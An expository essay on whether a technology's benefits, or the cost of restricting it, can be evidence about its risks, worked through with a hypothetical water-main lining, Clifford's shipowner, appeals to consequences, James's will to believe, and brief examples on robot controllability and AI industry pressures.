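# Whether a technology's benefits, or the costs of restricting it, can count as evidence about its risks

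## The question, and the claims it keeps apart

People who argue about the dangers of a technology often bring up how useful it is or what it would cost to restrict it. Someone may conclude that a new drug is safe because it seems very promising, or that a catastrophe is likely merely because they can picture it. Such inferences appear in disputes over both nuclear power and artificial intelligence. Whether any of them is sound depends on what a benefit or a cost can reveal about a risk, which is partly a question about evidence and partly one about decisions.

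The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gave a much-discussed example of a man getting this wrong in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and people have hinted to him that it may not be seaworthy. A thorough overhaul would cost him a great deal. He talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will look after the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors. He becomes sincerely convinced that the ship is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

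Clifford had himself survived a shipwreck, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010). He held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths and did not accept the owner's sincerity as a defence. He then supposed that the ship had arrived safely and made many more safe voyages, and asked whether this would lessen the owner's guilt. "Not one jot," he answered. The owner had the same information on the day of sailing in both versions and treated it the same way, and only luck made the outcomes differ. Clifford blamed him for forming his belief by stifling his doubts when he could have paid for an inspection. From this case, Clifford drew a general principle against believing anything on insufficient evidence.

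Clifford's shipowner had some real evidence, since a ship that has survived many storms is somewhat more likely to be sound than one about which nobody knows anything. But he used it to dismiss a question that an inspection could have settled. The expense of the overhaul had already influenced which doubts he pursued and when he stopped. Clifford never has him argue that the ship is sound because repairs are expensive, and hardly anyone argues that way openly. Clifford thought this kind of bias was hard to correct. One objection was that the owner could believe what he liked as long as he had the ship examined. Clifford replied that a man who even wishes to believe one side cannot investigate as fairly as a man in real doubt.

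A writer in The Spectator of 6 January 1877 complained that Clifford's example of the shipowner was slanted. The writer argued that the shipowner repels us because he had a financial interest in his belief, whereas a friend who sailed in the ship out of trust in him would have made, at worst, a "generous mistake". The writer thought Clifford was far too hard on credulity in general, but the two agree on the point that matters for risk, which is that a man with a stake in the answer should be wary of his own judgment.

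### Four claims about one technology

Suppose a company sells a spray-on lining for old water mains. The lining stops leaks, but it may also shed a compound that damages the kidneys. A town's decision about whether to use it involves at least four separate claims.

One is the risk claim, which states how probable and how severe the harm is. Suppose the town's engineers estimate a 20% chance that the lining sheds harmful amounts of the compound, in which case 50 people will fall ill. As Oxford University Press's *Risk and uncertainty* explains, engineers often multiply the two figures, which here gives 10 expected cases. But 10 certain cases would give the same product, so it is better to state probability and severity separately. This also helps with arguments that appeal to how terrible a harm would be, because the awfulness of kidney disease is already counted under severity and doesn't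 change the 20% probability.

The benefit claim is that the lining will save the town $3 million worth of water a year. This is also a factual claim with its own uncertainties, and salesmen may exaggerate it.

An acceptability claim is a claim that the risk is worth taking, all things considered. For example, someone might claim that $3 million a year justifies a one-in-five chance that 50 people will develop kidney disease. This depends on the risk claim and the benefit claim, but also on how much weight to give illness against money, and on who receives the money and who becomes ill, so two councillors could accept every figure in the engineers' report and still vote opposite ways.

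The last claim is about what rule to adopt. The council could forbid the lining, allow it only in mains that feed factories, or allow it everywhere and test the water each month. Settling the acceptability claim does not settle which rule is best. Even if the risk is not worth taking, a ban might be a mistake if contractors would switch to a worse sealant.

American regulators have an official version of part of this scheme. In 1983 a committee of the National Academies separated risk assessment from risk management. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* summarises risk assessment as describing the harm to health that people may suffer from exposure to a hazard. Risk management covers comparing regulatory options and choosing among them, and the committee included the economic and social effects of regulation there. Under that division,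 the cost of banning the lining does not belong in the estimate of how many kidneys it will damage.

Much of the confusion in ordinary speech comes from the word "safe", which can express either the risk claim or the acceptability claim. Traditional definitions make safety the inverse of risk, so that the lower the risk, the higher the safety. *Analysing Safety* reports this tradition but criticises it for ignoring gaps in our knowledge of the risk. In 1976 William Lowrance instead defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Mitcham, in *Risk and Safety*, calls this definition influential. A reviewer of Lowrance's book in Physics Today explained that, on this definition, scientists can measure or estimate a risk, but the public or its representatives have to decide whether the thing is safe.

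Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger added to Lowrance's definition that the people judging a risk need adequate knowledge of it. Langdon Winner thought the whole approach a loss because the old aim of eliminating a hazard gives way to endless weighing and comparing. American law nevertheless leans toward Lowrance's view. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court, reviewing an attempt to cut the permitted workplace exposure to benzene from 10 parts per million to 1, refused to equate "safe" with "risk-free". A National Academies text that discusses the case adds that workers earn an income from their jobs and are usually presumed to accept higher risks than people who gain little or nothing. That presumption concerns whether a risk is acceptable, since higher pay does not reduce the number of leukaemia cases that benzene causes.

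Suppose the mayor says that the lining is safe and points to the savings. If "safe" means "acceptable", this is a reasonable argument, because savings help to make a risk acceptable. But a resident may hear "safe" as "unlikely to hurt me" and stop filtering his water, though nobody has given him a reason to. Likewise, if a council calls the lining unsafe because the savings are too small to justify any risk, residents may come to believe that their water is poisonous.

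### What makes a fact evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is above one, the observation supports the claim; if it is below one, the observation counts against the claim; and if it is exactly one, the observation is not evidence either way.

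The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 20% chance that the lining sheds harmful amounts of the compound is odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory now soaks a sample, using a test that gives a positive result for 90% of harmful linings and, wrongly, for 15% of harmless ones. The test comes back positive. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new ones:

(1 : 4) × 6 = 6 : 4 = 3 : 2

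The probability of harm has risen from 20% to 60%. (A negative result would have had a ratio of 0.10 / 0.85, or about 0.12, lowering the probability to about 3%.) Next the council learns that the lining will save $3 million a year. If a saving of that size is equally probable for a harmful and a harmless lining, the ratio is one and the odds of harm stay at 3 to 2, as they would if the saving were $30 million.

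That conclusion holds only if benefit and harm are unconnected, and logic doesn't guarantee that they are. The ingredient that makes the lining grip the pipe might also be the one that leaches into the water, in which case large savings would be a mild sign of danger. Anyone who argues from benefit to risk has to identify a connection of this kind and say whether it makes greater benefit a sign of more risk or less.

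In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking gave the name "law of likelihood" to the principle that likelihood ratios measure evidence. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that he later came to think a ratio of a given size may not represent the same amount of evidence in every application, a problem the paper considers fixable. His doubt is about comparing the strength of evidence across applications, so it gives no reason to treat a ratio of one as evidence.

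This section also uses two other terms, independence and screening off. Two facts are independent when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) gives the example of a pair of dice. Learning that the first die shows a six doesn't change the probabilities for the second. But if you then learn that the two add up to seven, you know that the second die shows a one. So facts that are independent given what you know can stop being independent when you learn more.

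Screening off works the other way round, because learning one fact removes the connection between two others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a barometer and a storm. Falling mercury is evidence of a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the mercury, and if the barometer is broken and the mercury stays put, the storm is no less likely. The pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. In Yudkowsky's example, the facts form a chain. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. If you know only that it is night, you should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, you should put it at 90%, and learning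 that it is also night changes nothing.

The shipowner's repair bill fits this pattern. A high quotation from the shipyard can be evidence that the ship is dangerous, the opposite of what the owner wanted to believe, since a rotten ship usually costs more to refit than a sound one of the same size. Once a surveyor has checked every plank, the hull's known condition screens off the quotation, which then adds no further evidence about whether the voyage will be safe.

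### Consequences of what?

Arguments from "the consequences" are hard to assess until it is clear whether the consequences come from the technology or from restricting it. The lining reduces wasted water and may damage kidneys. Some effects of restricting it are just the loss of its benefits, as when the leaks continue and the town loses its $3 million. Others arise only from the restriction, such as the wages of inspectors or the harm done by whatever contractors use instead.

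Believing or saying that the lining is dangerous has another kind of effect, such as residents buying bottled water and house prices falling. These effects can occur even if the lining is harmless, and they may not occur if it is harmful but nobody has found out.

The writer in The Spectator illustrated the difference with, in effect, this example. Your whole fortune is in one enterprise, and someone brings you a plausible report that it is a fraud. If the report is true, you are ruined. If it is false but other people believe it, their panic ruins you too. You therefore have an interest in disbelieving the report and stopping the rumour early. But panic would ruin a sound enterprise as readily as a fraudulent one, so the prospect of panic is not evidence about which kind you own. At most, it is a reason to check quickly and to be careful whom you tell.

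### Four roles for a benefit

A benefit, or the cost of a restriction, can enter the argument about the lining in four ways. One is as evidence, which means it changes the odds of the risk claim because its likelihood ratio is not one. Anyone who relies on a benefit as evidence needs to explain why it would be more probable if the lining were harmless.

A technology's benefits, or the costs of restricting it, may instead affect the standard of proof, meaning how sure people should be before they treat the danger as established. Suppose a town council puts the probability of harm at 60% after a positive test. That may be enough to justify a ban if a mistaken one would do little harm. If a mistaken ban would leave the town short of water in a drought, the council might reasonably wait for a second test, even though the probability of harm is still 60%.

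A benefit can also be weighed against a risk that nobody disputes when deciding whether to use a technology. A council that expects lining its water mains to cause some kidney disease may still line them if it expects a water shortage to do more harm.

Finally, a benefit can bias an estimate of risk. A councillor who likes the savings stops reading the laboratory report at the first reassuring page. His estimate of the danger falls, although the evidence has not changed. The shipowner did much the same. He could honestly have weighed the price of an overhaul against the danger, though the passengers, who carried the risk, would have deserved a say. But he would then have had to admit that he was sending out a doubtful ship to save money, and he avoided this by persuading himself that it was sound.

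## Appeals to consequences and practical reasons for belief

An appeal to consequences infers that a claim is true or false from how good or bad it would be if the claim were true, or if people believed it or acted on it. For the water-main lining, the argument goes like this:

1. If the lining sheds a harmful compound, the town will have to give it up.
2. Giving it up would be very bad.
3. Therefore the lining does not shed a harmful compound.

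The conclusion would follow if the town would not have to give up the lining. But the speaker claims only that giving it up would be very bad, so he has to assume that people never have to accept such a loss. Hardly anyone would agree with that assumption if he stated it, since towns close bridges they need and farmers slaughter infected herds.

The two stated premises also work against each other. The worse it would be to give up the lining, the less obvious it is that the town would have to do so, even if the lining were harmful. If the alternative were a summer without water, the council might reasonably keep the lining and hand out filters. So if giving something up would be very bad, that may be a reason to live with a danger, but this is an acceptability claim, and anyone who makes it admits that the danger may be real.

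A speaker could instead assume something narrower, for example that the town's engineers would never have let the town depend on a lining they had not tested. The town's dependence would then be some evidence that the lining is safe, but only because it would indicate that the lining had been tested. How much the town would suffer without the lining would still add no evidence that it is safe.

The same mistake can also lead someone to believe in a danger. A resident reasons that if the lining is harmful and the town ignores the danger, 50 people will get kidney disease. That would be terrible, so he concludes that the lining is harmful. He assumes, without saying so, that a danger is real whenever ignoring it would be disastrous. On that assumption, he could prove any danger by describing it as bad enough, and imagining 5,000 cases instead of 50 would make his proof stronger. The mayor and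 the resident could also start from true stated premises about the same lining and reach opposite conclusions.

The resident's premises do support something, namely testing the water soon and perhaps filtering it until the results arrive.

### Two sound arguments that look similar

Appeals to consequences persuade people partly because they resemble good arguments. Two argumentation theorists at the University of Amsterdam, van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *And then you are left holding the baby!*, set the fallacy beside two sound forms. One is the ordinary practical argument, which recommends or rejects an action because of its effects. The other is *reductio ad absurdum*, which rejects a claim because it implies something false. Applied to the lining, the pairs look like this:

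| Sound argument | Fallacious look-alike |
|---|---|
| The town should keep the lining, because removing it would waste $3 million worth of water a year. | The lining is harmless, because removing it would waste $3 million worth of water a year. |
| The lining is not shedding the compound, because if it were, the compound would be in the tap water, and careful tests find none there. | The lining is not shedding the compound, because if it were, the compound would be in the tap water, and that would be dreadful. |

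In the top row, only the conclusion differs. In the sound version the conclusion is a recommendation to act, though the argument may still be weak if the lining does a lot of harm. In the bottom row, the conclusions are the same, but the last step is a fact in the sound version and a feeling in the other.

Some words can mean either that a claim is false or that it is unwelcome. Van Eemeren and Garssen give the example of a man who rejects evolution because it would make us descendants of apes, "and that is absurd". If "absurd" means "false", his argument is valid but he still needs to prove that premise, whereas if it means "horrible", he gives no reason to think evolution is false. "Unthinkable" and "unacceptable" can be ambiguous in the same way in disputes about technology.

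The conclusion of an appeal to consequences can also be ambiguous. One alternative physician is quoted as calling it careless, and even untruthful, to describe cancer as mainly uncontrollable cell growth, because this destroys patients' confidence in their power to heal themselves. If he meant that doctors should choose their words more carefully, the effect on patients is relevant. But calling the description untruthful is a claim about what cancer is, and patients' confidence has no bearing on that.

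Van Eemeren and Garssen tested whether this kind of ambiguity makes the fallacy more acceptable. They gave 31 adults with no training in argumentation theory 35 short written conversations and asked them to rate the last remark in each from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one conversation, Lisa says that the sun will plausibly never stop functioning, because otherwise life on earth would become impossible. Open fallacies like hers averaged 2.10. In another, Sanne says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because seeing it that way would give men an unintended advantage in job applications. Disguised fallacies like hers averaged 3.13, while sound practical arguments averaged 5.58.

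The disguise therefore raised the argument's rating by about one point, although people still rated the disguised fallacy below the middle of the scale. The experiment was small, with only five conversations of each type. It is also unclear whether the disguise fooled anyone, because a reader who took Sanne to be giving advice about how employers should think would have been rating a different and better argument. The result does suggest that people readily notice an appeal to consequences when the conclusion is plainly factual, so it is worth asking a speaker to state the conclusion that way.

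### Arguing for the wrong conclusion

Some logicians use the term "appeal to consequences" broadly, and in that sense such appeals are not always fallacies. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* (2009), considered many of them quite reasonable. In his basic pattern, the premise is that an action will plausibly have bad consequences and the conclusion is that nobody should take it. A doctor argues this way when she tells a patient to eat less salt because it raises blood pressure.

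Walton listed three questions a listener can ask about an argument from consequences: how probable the consequences are, what evidence supports them, and whether there are opposite consequences. If the speaker has no good answers, the argument is weak but not necessarily fallacious. To answer the first two questions, the speaker needs a risk claim and evidence for it. So someone who wants to ban the lining because of its consequences must already have an estimate of the danger, and cannot get one from the argument for the ban.

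Walton's main example of the fallacy comes from a 1964 logic textbook by Nicholas Rescher. A speaker argues that the United States had justice on its side in its war with Mexico in the 1840s because questioning this is unpatriotic and would comfort the country's enemies. Walton pointed out that this may be a perfectly good reason for a different conclusion, that people should not question the justice of the war in public. Listeners easily confuse the two conclusions, so the speaker seems to have proved that the war was just when he has only given a reason not to question it publicly.

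Another of Walton's examples is an argument that a jury should find a defendant guilty because acquitting him will lead to riots. The prospect of riots might justify moving the trial to another city or changing its date, but it is not evidence that he committed the crime.

Walton also explained why people fall for this. In his account, the speaker begins in a discussion about what is true, where he is expected to give evidence, and then shifts without notice to a discussion about what to do. His reasons are good in the second discussion, so nobody notices that he never gave the evidence the first one required. A shift in the opposite direction can help. For example, legislators debating a dam can decide better if they stop to ask engineers and ecologists what it would do.

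This account is hard to apply because one has to know which discussion the speaker was supposed to be having. Walton conceded that there is very little evidence about this in the Mexican War example. A council meeting about the lining may well cover both the chemistry and the budget, and a councillor may not know which he is talking about. It is easier to ask what his reasons would support if they were true. The $3 million supports using the lining, and the prospect of a panic supports announcing the laboratory's results with care, but neither supports the claim that the lining is harmless.

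### Believing something because it is useful

A deeper objection is that Walton's remedy assigns usefulness to actions and evidence to beliefs, but beliefs can be useful too. Van Eemeren and Garssen quote a German airman, shot down on a supply flight to Stalingrad, who told his Soviet captors that "we have got to believe that Germany will win the war" and asked what use there was in going on otherwise. He may have been right that he needed the belief. His need was a practical reason for belief, a consideration that makes a belief useful to hold without making it more likely to be true.

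The best-known argument from practical reasons is Pascal's wager. It differs from the crude argument, which an argumentation dictionary's entry on *Ad consequentiam* gives as an example, that God must exist because otherwise many people are praying for nothing. The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, retold the wager in his own words. Pascal supposed that reason cannot tell us whether God exists and treated belief as a bet. A believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and loses at most something finite if he does not. If p is the probability that God exists and c is the cost of a religious life, the expected value of believing is

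p × ∞ − (1 − p) × c = ∞

for any p above zero. The answer is the same whether the probability is one in two or one in a million, and the wager does nothing to raise it. Pascal's conclusion was about what to do. He told the doubter to take holy water and have masses said, and promised that belief would come.

James thought Pascal's wager would persuade only people already inclined to believe. He imagined the Mahdi, a promised redeemer in Islam, writing to Christians with the same offer of infinite happiness and failing to persuade them. His example also shows that the same calculation can recommend two incompatible beliefs, whereas evidence for one of them would not also support the other.

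A similar calculation is possible for a technology. Someone might say that even a one-in-a-billion chance of unlimited catastrophe outweighs any benefit. That may or may not be a good reason for precautions, but the chance is still one in a billion, so they shouldn't describe the catastrophe as likely.

Many philosophers define a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argued that this definition runs together two different sets of considerations. A blog post about her paper, *Constitutive and Extrinsic Reasons* (2005), gives the example of being offered a million dollars to believe that grass is blue. Hieronymi calls considerations like the money, which bear on whether the belief would be good to have, "extrinsic" reasons. She calls considerations like the colour of a lawn, which bear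 on whether grass is blue, "constitutive" reasons. The distinction also applies to other attitudes. Sharadin's *Reasons Wrong and Right* (2015) contrasts admiring someone because she is generous with admiring her because she will pay you to.

The savings from the lining are even less of a reason for belief than the million dollars, because the town saves water by using the lining, not by believing it is harmless. A council that put the chance of harm at 60% could keep using it and still save the whole $3 million. The savings are therefore a reason to use the lining, and they become a reason to believe it is harmless only if the council cannot bring itself to act without reassurance. The practical reasons for that belief are benefits of holding it, such as sleeping better and not worrying about kidney damage.

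Some philosophers, including Susanna Rinard, deny that practical reasons are the wrong kind of reason for belief. Even if they are right and better sleep can be a reason to believe that the lining is harmless, better sleep would not stop the lining from shedding the compound, so it could not be a reason for anyone else to lower their estimate of the danger. A defender of practical reasons can accept this, because the dispute is about what a person should believe, not what makes a belief true.

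Practical reasons for belief face a further difficulty when the belief is about a danger to the believer. Suppose that believing the lining harmless would spare a resident worry and water filters, which he values at $500 in total. If the lining is in fact harmful, drinking unfiltered water will cost him, on average, $10,000 in illness. At a 20% chance of harm, the expected cost of his belief is 0.20 × $10,000 = $2,000, so he would do better without it. If a negative laboratory test lowers the chance to about 3%, the expected cost falls to $300 and the belief is worth having. He therefore needs an estimate of the danger, unaffected by his wish for comfort, before he can tell whether the belief is useful. Once he has that estimate, he will find it hard to believe anything else unless he talks himself out of it, as Clifford's shipowner did.

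### James and the forced choice

Clifford held that we should never believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that we have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that they can conflict, since someone who believes nothing avoids every error but misses every truth. He thought Clifford's rule expressed a "private horror of becoming a dupe", and compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

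William James defended a right to let our "passional nature" (our hopes, fears and other feelings) decide between two hypotheses, but only if the choice meets four conditions. Both hypotheses must be real possibilities for the person choosing. The choice must be forced, so that declining to choose has the same result as choosing one side. It must be momentous, as an irreversible decision or a unique opportunity would be. And the evidence must not be able to settle it. James believed that religion met these conditions, because a person who waits for proof loses the benefits of faith just as surely as one who rejects it.

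The lining case meets some of James's conditions. Both hypotheses are believable, and the risk of kidney disease makes the choice momentous. James was also right that waiting is not neutral, since the lining will either stay in the pipes or stay out of them while the council postpones its vote. But a laboratory can investigate whether the lining sheds the compound, and James excluded such questions from his argument. He wrote that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and he advised keeping an open mind until the evidence comes in.

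James might still have objected that a council may have to vote before the test is finished. He came close to identifying belief with a willingness to act, and on that view, voting to install the lining would mean believing it harmless. But people often act without making up their minds. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a 30% chance of rain doesn't have to believe that it will rain. Likewise, a council that puts the chance of harm at 20% can install the lining, order monthly tests and record the 20% estimate without believing that the lining is harmless.

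### When confidence changes the risk

James had a better case against Clifford, in which the belief itself affects the facts. It comes from another essay, "The Sentiment of Rationality", and Lee (1999) reprints the passage in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*. A climber in the Alps is stuck where the only escape is a terrible leap. He has never made one, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, he keeps his nerve and gets across, but if he has just read Clifford and refuses to trust an untested ability, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, and then falls.

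Suppose someone would succeed at a task 80% of the time if he felt confident and 40% of the time if he felt afraid. If putting his chances at 80% would make him confident, and putting them at 40% would make him afraid, then whichever estimate he adopts will be accurate. The evidence he has before deciding therefore doesn't favor either one. He can adopt the more useful estimate without believing anything against the evidence, and it would be perverse to tell him not to.

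The example has limits, though. James's climber feels sure that he will not miss, which an 80% chance of success doesn't justify. If only certainty will steady his legs, the useful belief is partly false even though it may save him. If the far ledge is thirty metres away, confidence won't help. And if there is a safe path round the back, confidence may kill him by leading him to jump. To judge whether the belief is useful, one has to know what it would cause him to do and how much difference that would make.

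James also gave the example of a train robbery. A few highwaymen can rob a whole train because they trust one another to act together, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If all the passengers believed that everyone would rise at once, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. James thought it insane to forbid a belief that can help make itself true. But this belief comes true only if enough passengers share it. A passenger who adopts it alone will stand up and be shot, so he needs evidence about the others.

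Confidence could affect technological risks in the same ways. A pilot who panics may crash an aircraft she could have landed, and depositors who lose faith in a sound bank may ruin it. With many hazards, however, confidence makes things worse. Residents' beliefs will not affect whether the lining sheds its compound, but they will affect how many people drink it. Suppose a harmful lining would make 50 people ill if nobody took precautions, and a warning persuades half of them to use filters that work. Then 25 fall ill, whereas all 50 would have fallen ill if the town had told everyone the lining was harmless.

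This is why a risk claim should state the precautions it assumes. A doctor who predicts 50 cases "if people go on drinking unfiltered water" is not wrong if they filter it and only 25 fall ill. Without the condition, a warning that frightened people into filtering their water would look like a false alarm. The condition also separates the chemistry from people's behaviour, since only the behaviour depends on what they believe.

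### Whether to say it

Stating a true claim about risk can do harm. James recalled a leading biologist who told him that even if telepathy were real, scientists ought to band together to keep it suppressed, because it would undermine the uniformity of nature, on which science depends. The biologist at least separated whether telepathy exists from whether to admit it, though James suspected that the same worry kept scientists from looking at the evidence at all.

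Jessica Taylor's *dialogue on appeals to consequences* (2019), published on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, shows how the two questions get mixed up. An imaginary charity, People Against Drowning Puppies, claims to have saved 2,170 puppies in a year on a budget of $1.2 million, or about $553 each. Carter says he has talked to former employees and calculated that the real number is 138, or about $8,700 each. Quinn replies that saying this is bad, whether or not it is true, because donors will stop giving and more puppies will drown.

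Carter answers that bad consequences don't make a statement false. Quinn agrees but says they can still be a reason not to make it. Carter then asks how Quinn knows the consequences would be bad. Quinn answers that the charity is a good one and deserves the money, which is the claim Carter's figures call into question. When Carter repeats the figures, Quinn objects again that it is bad to say such things, using his opinion of the charity to exclude the evidence against it.

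Taylor proposes considering consequences when setting the rules of a discussion, such as a rule protecting people's privacy, and leaving individuals free to keep quiet about what they know. Once a factual discussion is under way, though, Taylor thinks nobody should answer a claim by saying that making it is harmful.

Jeff Kaufman, in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019), replied that Taylor's case was too easy, since exposing an ineffective charity does more good than harm. He proposed a harder one, in which a researcher runs a small study of a new infant vaccine and finds elevated rates of autism in the vaccinated group. Newspapers might report that scientists had finally admitted that vaccines cause autism, a general belief that is false and harmful. Parents would then refuse unrelated vaccines, and people would die of measles. Kaufman thought the researcher should tell regulators and other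 researchers and seek funding for a larger study, but should not go to the mainstream press. He would let people speak freely among friends and colleagues, but expect more care with large audiences who lack the context.

This is good advice, but people can misuse it as Quinn did. A response beneath Taylor's dialogue pointed out that if the study really had found a link, that would be some reason to doubt that such fears are groundless. The researcher should therefore first adjust her estimate of the danger, even if only slightly, and then use the new estimate to decide whom to tell. If she decides to stay silent before doing this, she'll be relying on an estimate that leaves out her own results.

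Another participant in the replies to Taylor's dialogue asked what to do when one is only 55% sure that a charity is dishonest. He suggested first asking the charity for an explanation or raising the matter privately with friends, because a mistaken public accusation would do lasting damage. With the lining, delay is also risky, because residents keep drinking the water while the company prepares its answer. A health officer who is 60% sure after one positive test could tell residents exactly that and recommend filters until a second test is finished. This would let them protect themselves without her exaggerating the risk.

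Information can also be dangerous because people could use it to do harm. One reply cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would have good reason to keep the method secret, especially because it works. He could still warn a government that easily made bombs were possible without publishing the instructions, though a warning might lead other people to look for them.

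Habitual silence also weakens the evidence others rely on. Suppose the laboratory testing the lining announces "no problem found" only when its test is negative. That happens with 10% of harmful linings and 85% of harmless ones, so a resident who hears the announcement can lower his estimate of the chance of harm from 20% to about 3%. Now suppose that, to avoid alarm, the laboratory makes the same announcement after half of its positive results. People would then hear it for 55% of harmful linings and 92.5% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio would be about 0.59, and a resident who knew of the practice could lower his estimate only to about 13%. If the laboratory concealed every positive result, it would make the announcement after every test, so he would have no reason to change his estimate, even when the water was clean.

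## When benefits or costs are indirect evidence about risk

The town council could learn nothing about the lining's chemistry from the $3 million, because nobody had shown a connection between the two. With other technologies, benefits or costs are connected to risk, perhaps through the product's design, the way a government decides what to allow, or how people behave when there is money to make or lose. A benefit or cost can then justify raising or lowering an estimate of the risk.

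### When the same quality makes a thing useful and safe

A drill that stops as soon as you release the trigger makes neater holes and injures fewer people. Someone who knows only that carpenters like a drill therefore has some reason to think it is safe.

Suppose a firm has built a new warehouse robot, and there is a 60% chance that it is controllable, meaning that it reliably does what its operators tell it and stops when they tell it to stop. A controllable robot has a 90% chance of being useful and an uncontrollable one has a 30% chance. The chance that it seriously injures someone in its first year is 5% if it is controllable and 40% if it is not. Before anyone has tried the robot, the chance of an injury is

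0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 40% = 19%

A warehouse now reports that the robot is useful. Out of 100 such robots, 60 would be controllable, and 54 of those would be useful. Of the 40 uncontrollable ones, 12 would be useful. So 54 of the 66 useful robots, or about 82%, are controllable, and the chance of an injury becomes

0.82 × 5% + 0.18 × 40% ≈ 11%

If the warehouse had found the robot useless, the chance would have risen to about 34%.

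The benefit is evidence about the risk here only because nobody has directly tested whether the robot obeys commands. Once engineers have the test result, the benefit adds no further evidence about the risk. If they find that the robot ignores commands, the chance of an injury is 40%, however useful the robot is to the warehouse.

The inference also fails if uncontrollable robots are just as likely to be useful as controllable ones. If 90% of them were useful, the warehouse's report would leave the estimate at 19%. This could easily happen when a defect rarely matters in ordinary work. A robot that obeys every routine command but keeps moving when someone falls in front of it would get excellent reviews until the first accident. Some qualities, such as a chainsaw's power, also make a thing both more useful and more dangerous.

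Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, linked control with usefulness in a 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site. He called the language models behind chatbots "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years because "more controllable, more steerable, better" systems would replace them. But many people already found these chatbots useful, so usefulness was weak evidence of control. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about his views, says he agrees that such models are uncontrollable but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. If so, the models are safe because they are weak, and developers are trying to make them more capable.

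### When someone has already rejected the worst proposals

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) reasoned that an activity with little benefit is unlikely to be very risky, because society would have forbidden it if it were. They therefore expected benefit and risk to rise together across the activities society allows. They did not measure this, but a simple example shows how it could happen, even though people tend to rate activities they consider riskier as less beneficial.

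Suppose inventors submit 100 proposals to a regulator, who rejects every proposal that combines low benefit with high risk:

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | 25 | 25 |
| Low benefit | 25 (all rejected) | 25 |

Before the regulator acts, a proposal's benefit tells you nothing about its risk, since half of the high-benefit proposals and half of the low-benefit ones are high-risk. Afterwards 75 proposals are left, of which 25, or one third, are high-risk. Learning that one of the 75 has a high benefit raises the chance that it is high-risk to 25 in 50, or one half, while learning that its benefit is low reduces the chance to zero.

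When a regulator weighs benefits against risks, approval is good evidence that a product with little benefit is safe, because a dangerous one would have been rejected. Approval is weaker evidence of safety for a product with a large benefit, since it could have been approved despite being dangerous. This is true even though the regulator's decision doesn't make any useful product more dangerous. Someone can therefore reasonably worry less about the side effects of an approved skin cream than about those of an approved cancer drug.

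Selection can even reverse the evidence from a shared cause. Suppose 10 of 50 high-benefit proposals are high-risk, compared with 40 of 50 low-benefit ones. Learning that a proposal is high-benefit then lowers the chance that it is high-risk from 50% to 20%. But if a regulator rejects the 40 proposals that are both low-benefit and high-risk, only 10 of the remaining 60 are high-risk, about 17%. Learning that one of these is high-benefit raises the chance to 20%. Two people could therefore disagree about whether high benefit is evidence of safety because one is considering all proposals and the other only the products on sale.

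All of this works only if the regulator can recognise danger and will tolerate more of it for a larger benefit. If nobody can tell which proposals are risky, rejecting some of them will not link benefit to risk. If the regulator refuses every high-risk proposal whatever its benefit, all the remaining proposals are low-risk, and benefit is again no evidence about risk. The risks of new technologies are often hard to judge in advance, so selection may be weak evidence in the cases where people would most like to rely on it.

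### When money buys both care and haste

A company with a valuable product has a lot to lose from an accident and can afford to prevent one. If a factory earns $100 million a year, you might reasonably guess that its owners have installed good sprinklers. That guess is weaker if someone else would pay for the damage from a fire.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that people can manage AI much as they managed earlier technologies, lists industries whose owners once competed by neglecting safety, including American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation. These industries were valuable, but customers and workers could not easily judge the dangers, and companies could leave other people to bear the losses. The essay says these races end when regulation makes companies bear the losses themselves. A technology's value is therefore evidence that a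 company is careful with it mainly where an accident would be expensive for that company.

Accidents also have to be traceable. When a car crashes, people can usually find out whether the car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The essay contrasts this with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the products cause, so a profitable company can have much less reason to spend money preventing those harms.

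Profit can also make companies hurry. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, told The Hub in 2023 that commercial pressure had led companies to connect powerful AI systems to the internet and teach them to write code, despite years of advice against both. A company that ignores such advice to keep up with its rivals is not spending its money on caution, though this doesn't prove that either step was a mistake.

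Even when a valuable product does become safer, people may use it so much more that total harm rises. Suppose a machine causes one accident in every 1,000 uses, and people use it 10,000 times a year, so there are 10 accidents a year. Its makers then reduce the rate to one accident in every 5,000 uses, and customers are so pleased that they use it 100,000 times a year. There are now 20 accidents a year, even though each use is five times safer.

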